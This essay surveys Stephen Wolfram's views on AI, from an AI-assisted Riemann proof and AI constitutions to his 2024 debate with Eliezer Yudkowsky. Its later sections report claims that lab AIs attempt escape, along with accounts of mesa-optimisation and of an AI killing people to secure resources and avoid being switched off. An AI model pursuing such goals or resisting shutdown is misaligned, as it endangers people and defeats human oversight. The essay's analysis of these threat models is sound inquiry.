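On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page announcement that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says that people could previously ask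 whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance as a test.

These results refute Wolfram's expectation that AI would struggle to help much at the frontier. Others shared that expectation. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November, his summary was that AI "suddenly became very good at proving theorems".

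Wolfram's doubts about formal proof have also held up poorly. In May he said that he did not completely see the point of formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since mathematicians know the structure of the argument well enough. He had also caught AI tools adding an axiom that might amount to the thing they were supposed to prove. The first objection makes sense for a proof that experts have read, but when a proof runs to 17 million lines, a machine check is the main reason to believe it. Lean can list the axioms a finished proof uses, so a checker can catch an added one.

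The Riemann proof does support his worry about understanding. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it "unreadable to humans". But five days after the announcement there was a 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer. A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation, but people looking for one have much less to read.

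His claim about who chooses the questions survives, mainly because neither result tested it. Bernhard Riemann posed his question 167 years ago, and people decided that it mattered. A better test would be for an AI to propose a new question that mathematicians took up because they found it fruitful. Such cases may come soon, since Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Wolfram could rightly reply that people would still have chosen the question by taking it up, but that choice would be closer to approving a proposal than to imagining one.

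Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, issued a statement on 11 September called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which said that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving them a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A month earlier, Collas (2026) had argued more sharply in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs are the "residue" of the work and human understanding is its product.

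Wolfram agrees with the medallists about understanding, but the case in his September essay relies on human imagination, which makes it more fragile. If AI came to ask excellent questions, the medallists could still say that people need to understand the answers, whereas Wolfram would have lost what he calls the core of the subject. But understanding is harder to recognise than a list of theorems. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, points out that hiring and prize committees have long used publications as a proxy for mathematical ability, and that publications are becoming a less reliable measure of it. Etingof and Gerovitch would have committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

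### The cat in the party hat

If human choices decide which regularities become science, another kind of mind might choose different ones. In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), Wolfram tried to get a sense of such minds by altering an image generator. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by numbers that encode a description, in this case "a cat in a party hat".

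He first kept the neural net unchanged and moved through its 2,304-dimensional space of possible images. Near the starting point, the pictures still showed cats, though they became increasingly odd and sometimes demonic. Further out, the cats disappeared, though in some places their hats remained for longer, and beyond that he found mostly abstract patterns. He calls the recognisable region "cat island" and the space between such islands "interconcept space". Random points there produced textures and images that almost looked like landscapes or people, for which there are no words.

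Then he altered the net itself, which has 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. Setting all the weights in one module to zero sometimes changed little more than the cat's expression. Zeroing other modules produced images with no visible connection to cats. Without the first or last module, the net produced pure noise. As he disabled more modules or mixed randomness into the weights, the cat gradually dissolved.

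Wolfram estimates that each island fills about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, of the space. This figure is less dramatic than it looks, because volume shrinks much faster with radius when there are many dimensions. A ball with 55% of the radius of a larger ball has about 17% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of its volume in 2,304 dimensions. So an island could reach more than halfway across the space in every direction and still fill only that tiny share. His conclusion still holds, since 30,000 common words allow about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and even if each string had its own island, together they would fill only about 10⁻⁵¹⁰ of the space. But volume is a poor measure of what people are missing, because much of that space may consist of textures that differ in ways no mind would have reason to care about.

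The altered nets are weaker evidence about alien minds than the unaltered generator, which learned from human pictures and still produces a great many images that fit no human concept. Wolfram himself compares knocking out a module to a stroke, and a damaged human-trained system is not much like a mind that grew up with other senses and needs.

### What a bigger brain would gain

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (21 May 2025), Wolfram suggests that the size of the human brain, roughly 100 billion neurons, may be connected to the number of common words in human languages, which tends to be about 30,000. A word such as "rock" compresses countless different sights into one concept, and each useful concept captures a pocket of reducibility. A larger brain could hold more such concepts. Artificial neural nets offer some support for this idea, because they have gained new abilities as they grew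 and can form millions of internal clusters that correspond to no human word. But the link is a conjecture. People may stop at 30,000 words because learning more takes too long, or because a word is useless if nobody else knows it.

He expects that speakers with more words would need less grammar and would communicate faster but more rigidly, as specialists do with jargon. Adults can keep perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and a mind with room for more could follow more deeply nested sentences. It might also easily handle higher levels of abstraction, such as operations that act on other operations. For a physical comparison, he notes that people could fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters, which had too much to control at once, until digital controllers did most of the flying. A mind that knew many fields could draw "grand analogies" between them, which he says might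 be fundamentally "beyond us".

A bigger brain still could not skip the steps of an irreducible process. Wolfram doubts that it could run arbitrary programs in its head, though it could use a computer for that, as people do. He thinks a brain that grew to take in the whole ruliad would no longer be a mind like ours, because it would have no single thread of experience. He imagines a bigger brain giving us simplified explanations, while we followed its real conversation about as well as a dog follows a discussion of philosophy, recognizing an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

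That is a large gap for a theory in which all sophisticated systems are computationally equivalent. It points to the main objection to using irreducibility as reassurance about AI, which is that a mind can be bound by the same ultimate limit as ours and still be far ahead of us. Someone who knows the formula for rule 90 will easily beat someone who has to run it step by step, even though neither has a shortcut for rule 30. Speed also matters. Wolfram notes that digital electronics runs about a million times faster than brains, and at that ratio, step-by-step work that takes a brain a year would take about half a minute.

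Wolfram can fairly reply that even a vastly superior mind would have to wait for some things. In the May livestream he pointed out that simulating a system of real molecules can be hopelessly slow compared with running the experiment, and thinking faster does not speed up the experiment. How far ahead of us such a mind could get therefore depends on how many useful shortcuts it could still find, and in which subjects. Under his theory there are infinitely many, but it does not establish how many of them a larger mind could find and we could not.

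## Does Wolfram think AI is dangerous, and how did Yudkowsky answer him?

Wolfram expects AI to surprise people, sometimes badly, and he thinks no set of rules can prevent this. He treats it as something to live with, like the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also doubts that anyone knows how to control advanced AI, but concludes it is likely to kill everyone.

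Both men spoke at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI in October 2016, eight years before their long public discussion. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reports that Yudkowsky compared a badly designed AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which multiplies and keeps at its one task whatever Mickey Mouse does. With AI, he said, no sorcerer would come home to stop it. He also said that AI is difficult in the same way as space probes: "Once you've launched it, it's out there." Wolfram's talk, published as *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (Wolfram, 2016), was about how to write an AI's instructions.

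### A constitution in code

Wolfram had explained his idea at length a few days earlier, in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (Wolfram, 2016). Someone who tells an AI to get cookies from the store doesn't add that it shouldn't steal them, so the AI also needs a code of conduct. Wolfram wanted people to write this "AI constitution" in a computational language, because the meanings of English words depend on how people happen to use them. The Wolfram Language wasn't ready for this in 2016, because it could represent a banana but had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat".

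Deciding what the constitution should require is harder. Wolfram imagines AIs that can shape how happiness is distributed among people, and asks which statistic they should maximise. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 1, 5 and 9. One policy changes the scores to 1, 5 and 15, and another to 1, 7 and 9. The first gives the higher mean (7 against about 5.7), the second the higher median (7 against 5), and neither helps the person who is worst off. Wolfram thinks neither mathematics nor any law of nature can determine which policy is right.

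He also rejects short lists of principles such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He compares them to the axioms of arithmetic. Any finite set of axioms that describes the ordinary whole numbers also describes systems with strange extra "numbers", and he expects any finite set of rules for AI to permit things its writers never intended. The analogy proves less than he suggests, because a finite set of rules can still guarantee particular things, just as 2 + 2 is still 4 in those strange systems.

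Wolfram expected different groups to adopt different constitutions, and he worried about how any of them would change. If a rule required people to revise 1% of the code every year, for example, they would still have to decide which 1%.

AI companies have since adopted the word "constitution", but they don't write their constitutions in code. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude that is 79 pages of ordinary language (Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Lawfare reports that employees of the AI companies write most of these documents.

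### A market for rankings

On 25 June 2019 Wolfram testified about a narrower version of the problem before a US Senate subcommittee that was examining how companies such as Facebook and YouTube choose what each user sees. In his written testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement* (Wolfram, 2019), he argued that inspecting the software would not help, because people can't expect an understandable explanation of what a trained neural net does. Hiding sensitive facts about users from the system would not help much either, since it could work them out from other data. He recalls in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* (Wolfram, 2019) that he did not want to go to Washington only to say that everything was impossible. In the week or so before the hearing, he came up with two schemes that each let users choose an outside company they trust.

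In one scheme, the outside company is a "final ranking provider". The platform turns each video and each user into a list of numbers, which the provider uses to rank the videos. The provider's program runs on the platform's computers, so private data stays there. The platform still sells the advertising and pays the provider a commission.

In the other scheme, a "constraint provider" writes a rule, such as showing users equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items on average. The platform then trains a version of its system to follow that rule. Wolfram thought this would be somewhat harder to build.

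John Thune, who chaired the subcommittee, singled out Wolfram in a piece published the following week. Thune (2019) wrote that he had asked the witnesses how to provide "far more transparency and explanation". Wolfram had told him not to expect this from the systems themselves.

The schemes would give users more power over platforms, but users could still choose a provider that shows them content meant to outrage them. Wolfram accepts this and says they would at least know what they had chosen. He also suggests a system could show people their usual content 80% of the time and other points of view the other 20%. Such a market depends on people being able to notice a bad result and switch providers. It offers little protection against an AI that harms people who never chose it, or does harm that nobody can undo.

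### Jobs, goals and the weather

ChatGPT led Wolfram to publish *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) in March 2023. He starts with jobs, arguing that automation removes an occupation but also makes something cheap and plentiful, which creates new occupations. Automatic switching put telephone operators out of work, for example, but the larger telecommunications industry that followed employed many more people than the switchboards had.

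He checked this pattern against US census records of people's occupations since 1850. Agriculture fell from just over half of all jobs in 1850 to only a few percent now. Construction kept roughly the same share for a century and a half, which he puts down to buildings becoming more complex as the work became more automated. Even after sudden inventions, large changes in the number of jobs took decades. He expects new work to keep appearing because of computational irreducibility, which means that there is no shortcut to predicting what some processes will do. However much people automate, something unforeseen will happen and someone will have to deal with it.

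That someone need not be a person. The census records people moving into work that the machines of the time could not do, but it includes no machine that could learn the new work as quickly as they could. Even if irreducibility guarantees new problems, people may not be the best or cheapest at solving them.

Wolfram says people will still choose the goals. He argues that a computational system, once started, follows its rules, so AIs that exist only on computers have to "get their goals from outside". Even if he is right, a few people could choose those goals while most people have no paid work.

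His own essay also gives a reason to doubt that people will choose the goals. He says that AIs trained on human behaviour may inherit a "drive to win", perhaps even against us. Such a goal would come from outside the AI, but nobody would have chosen it. Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs in laboratories already sometimes try to escape, though they are not close to succeeding. He also said there are early signs of "weird alien drives". Soares is arguing for a position, and an escape attempt in a test does not establish that a model has a lasting goal. But if developers did not intend the behaviour, training can give a system aims they did not choose.

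In the longer run, Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" to run much of the world's infrastructure. He compares it to nature, which people can partly predict and have learned to live with. There might be an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and people would have to arrange their civilisation to withstand it. He acknowledges that our ancestors had billions of years to adapt to nature, while AI is new. A more important difference is that an AI pursuing a goal may look for a way around whatever blocks it, whereas a storm does not change course because someone has built a sea wall. The comparison is also not very reassuring, because most of the species nature has produced are extinct.

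### What can anyone guarantee?

Wolfram argues that nobody can guarantee an AI will never do anything bad. An AI that makes full use of computation will do irreducible computations, and nobody can run these in advance for every situation the AI might face. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to limit the system to reducible computations, which gives up some of the power of computation.

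This claim is too strong, because many particular guarantees can be proved. Suppose a neural net controls a motor, and the last line of the program replaces any speed above 10 with 10. We can prove from that line alone that the program will never output a speed above 10, however irreducible the net's computation is. The net can still compute anything it could before. Wolfram allows that people can be sure of some "computationally reducible features", and the speed limit is one, though an engineer added it on purpose.

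Harm in general is much harder to rule out than excessive speed. A slow motor can still crush a hand, and a proof that an AI is harmless would need an exact definition of harm and an accurate model of everything the AI might affect. Engineers can prove useful limits on what a system does, but they can't prove that it will behave well in every respect. This conclusion is narrower than Wolfram's, but it still undermines any plan that relies on a complete list of rules.

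Wolfram points out that nobody can prove a human leader won't do something crazy either, and many have. But we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. People can tolerate unpredictable systems when they can correct mistakes afterwards. According to Conn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said at the 2016 conference that he was worried about the mistakes people get to make only once. Wolfram himself makes a point very close to Yudkowsky's point about the space probe when he says that if AIs ran everything autonomously under a fixed constitution, there would be no room for the patches that people add to human laws.

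Wolfram also uses irreducibility to reassure. Some people fear that an AI could improve itself until it became a single "apex intelligence" that dominated everything else. He replies that no system can be best at everything, because some possible program will always exceed any given achievement. His example uses Turing machines. For any number of steps N, some machine M runs for longer than N steps and still halts:

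$$\forall N\ \exists M:\quad N < \mathrm{steps}(M) < \infty$$

This is true. For example, a program can beat a million steps by counting to a million and one and then stopping. But it doesn't follow that no AI will dominate. Every finite list of whole numbers has a largest member, even though there is no largest whole number. Similarly, only finitely many AIs exist at any time, and one of them could be ahead of all the others at everything that matters for power. A better program may be possible, but someone has to find it, build it and run it, and the leading AI might prevent that.

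Several evenly matched AIs could also endanger people, just as two equally strong armies endanger a village they are fighting over. Wolfram partly concedes the point about timing. He says that an "ecosystem" of AIs is inevitable in the end but may not exist in the shorter term, and that the current tendency to centralise AI could make its behaviour less stable. People would have to survive until the ecosystem formed to benefit from it.

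### Four hours with Yudkowsky

In April 2024 Wolfram still sounded uncommitted. When the interviewer in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* asked whether we are too panicked about AI or not panicked enough, he replied, "Depends who 'we' is". Some people he met were convinced that AIs would "eat us all", and others thought they were too stupid to do anything interesting.

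Wolfram's discussion with Yudkowsky came out on 11 November 2024 and lasts 4 hours and 19 minutes. This account relies on the show notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) and on what listeners wrote about it, so it gives the substance of the arguments and not their exact wording. Yudkowsky objects even to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes him saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

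Much of the early argument was about what it means for an AI to want something. Wolfram suspected that saying a machine "wants" something attributes a human trait to it. He has a reasonable point, because physicists often have two descriptions of the same event. They can say that light bends when it enters water because it slows down, or because it takes the quickest route, and the second description doesn't imply that light wants to arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the AI having human desires. If a system reliably steers events towards a certain outcome, and finds another route when something gets in the way, it is a problem for people in its path whether or not they say it "wants" that outcome. According to one listener, Yudkowsky complained towards the end that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first.

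Wolfram also suggested that an AI might have a completely different but equally valid understanding of physics. That may be so, but people can still ask in their own terms whether they would be alive afterwards.

They also disagreed about prediction. Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility, but Yudkowsky's case depends on predicting the outcome, not each step. An ordinary player facing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. As with the cellular automata that became simple when researchers ignored fine detail, the outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Wolfram's best reply is that everyone knows what counts as winning at chess, whereas it is much harder to predict where an AI will end up if nobody knows its goal.

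That made it important to ask where unintended goals might come from, and Wolfram contributed most on this question. He worked out for himself that training fits together pieces of computation whose accidental quirks could later lead to unwanted behaviour. In one of his own minimal models, for example, he trained an array to die out after exactly 30 steps, but the training did not determine what it would do from a different starting row.

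Yudkowsky worries about a more serious version, which researchers call mesa-optimisation. A training process that selects for one result may produce a system that pursues a different one. The usual example is human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. The example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often AI training will cause one.

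By the later hours they had reached the central question, whether a very capable AI with a more or less arbitrary goal would kill people. Yudkowsky thinks it generally would, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more materials and energy, and with nobody able to switch the AI off. People use those resources and might try to switch it off, so the AI would have a reason to kill them even if it didn't hate them. In Bostrom's thought experiment, which Conn also describes, a machine built to make paper clips runs out of metal and starts taking apart everything else.

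Wolfram did not share the intuition that most goals are lethal. He compared possible goals to mollusc shells, which seem to occur in every possible shape, each with some place in its environment. His strongest argument is that most possible programs, such as rule 30, do nothing that concerns us, and that nobody knows how to compare the number of dangerous goals with the number of harmless ones. But companies do not choose programs at random. They look for systems that can carry out difficult projects in the human world, and those systems would have the most use for resources and freedom from interference.

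Yudkowsky therefore has the better argument for treating the danger as serious. His confidence in the outcome is harder to justify, because it also assumes that the AI's goals would be ambitious enough to displace people and that nobody would catch the problem while it was still small. An AI whose only goal was to finish one proof, and which was indifferent to being switched off afterwards, would have much less reason to take over anything.

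### What changed afterwards

Wolfram moved partway toward Yudkowsky's view. In his closing remarks, he said that he understood Yudkowsky's argument better and could be persuaded, but that he couldn't process so much in real time. He also urged Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, since the two men had different intuitions. This was a fair request, although one listener complained that Yudkowsky had spent the previous three hours trying to do that.

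Listeners familiar with Yudkowsky's work were often exasperated. Several thought that Wolfram had not done the reading and had wasted the first hour or more on side issues. Some also blamed Yudkowsky for spending too long on contrived examples and failing to reach people new to his ideas. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) was more favorable. The blogger had expected the two to talk past each other but thought they "manage to find one another by the 4th hour". He still found it hard to recommend the whole conversation, and estimated that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words.

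The blogger also noticed that Wolfram says he is used to computers being smarter than he is, and regards the universe as smarter too. This helps explain his calm, but neither the universe nor those computers were trying to evade his control.

Since then, Wolfram has made remarks that support both sides. His 2025 essay on bigger brains describes a dog that catches only a word or two of the conversation, which supports Yudkowsky's case. His remark that October about a harness for the LLM sounds more reassuring, but he was talking about making LLMs useful, not about preventing extinction. In a livestream on 6 March 2026, a viewer asked whether humans might be unable to discover whole branches of science until they invent new senses. Wolfram replied, "Almost certainly, yes", and gave the telescope and the microscope as precedents (*Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM March 6 2026 Transcript*,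 2026). An AI with better instruments than ours could presumably gain a similar advantage.

One listener was impressed by how Wolfram had thought through unfamiliar arguments on air, and gave a 20% chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose ambitious frontier AI research. When that period ended in May 2026, his company was selling its Foundation Tool to developers of LLM systems. In 2026 he also reissued his 2023 essay as an ebook, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026), which still has a chapter called "So Will It End Badly?"
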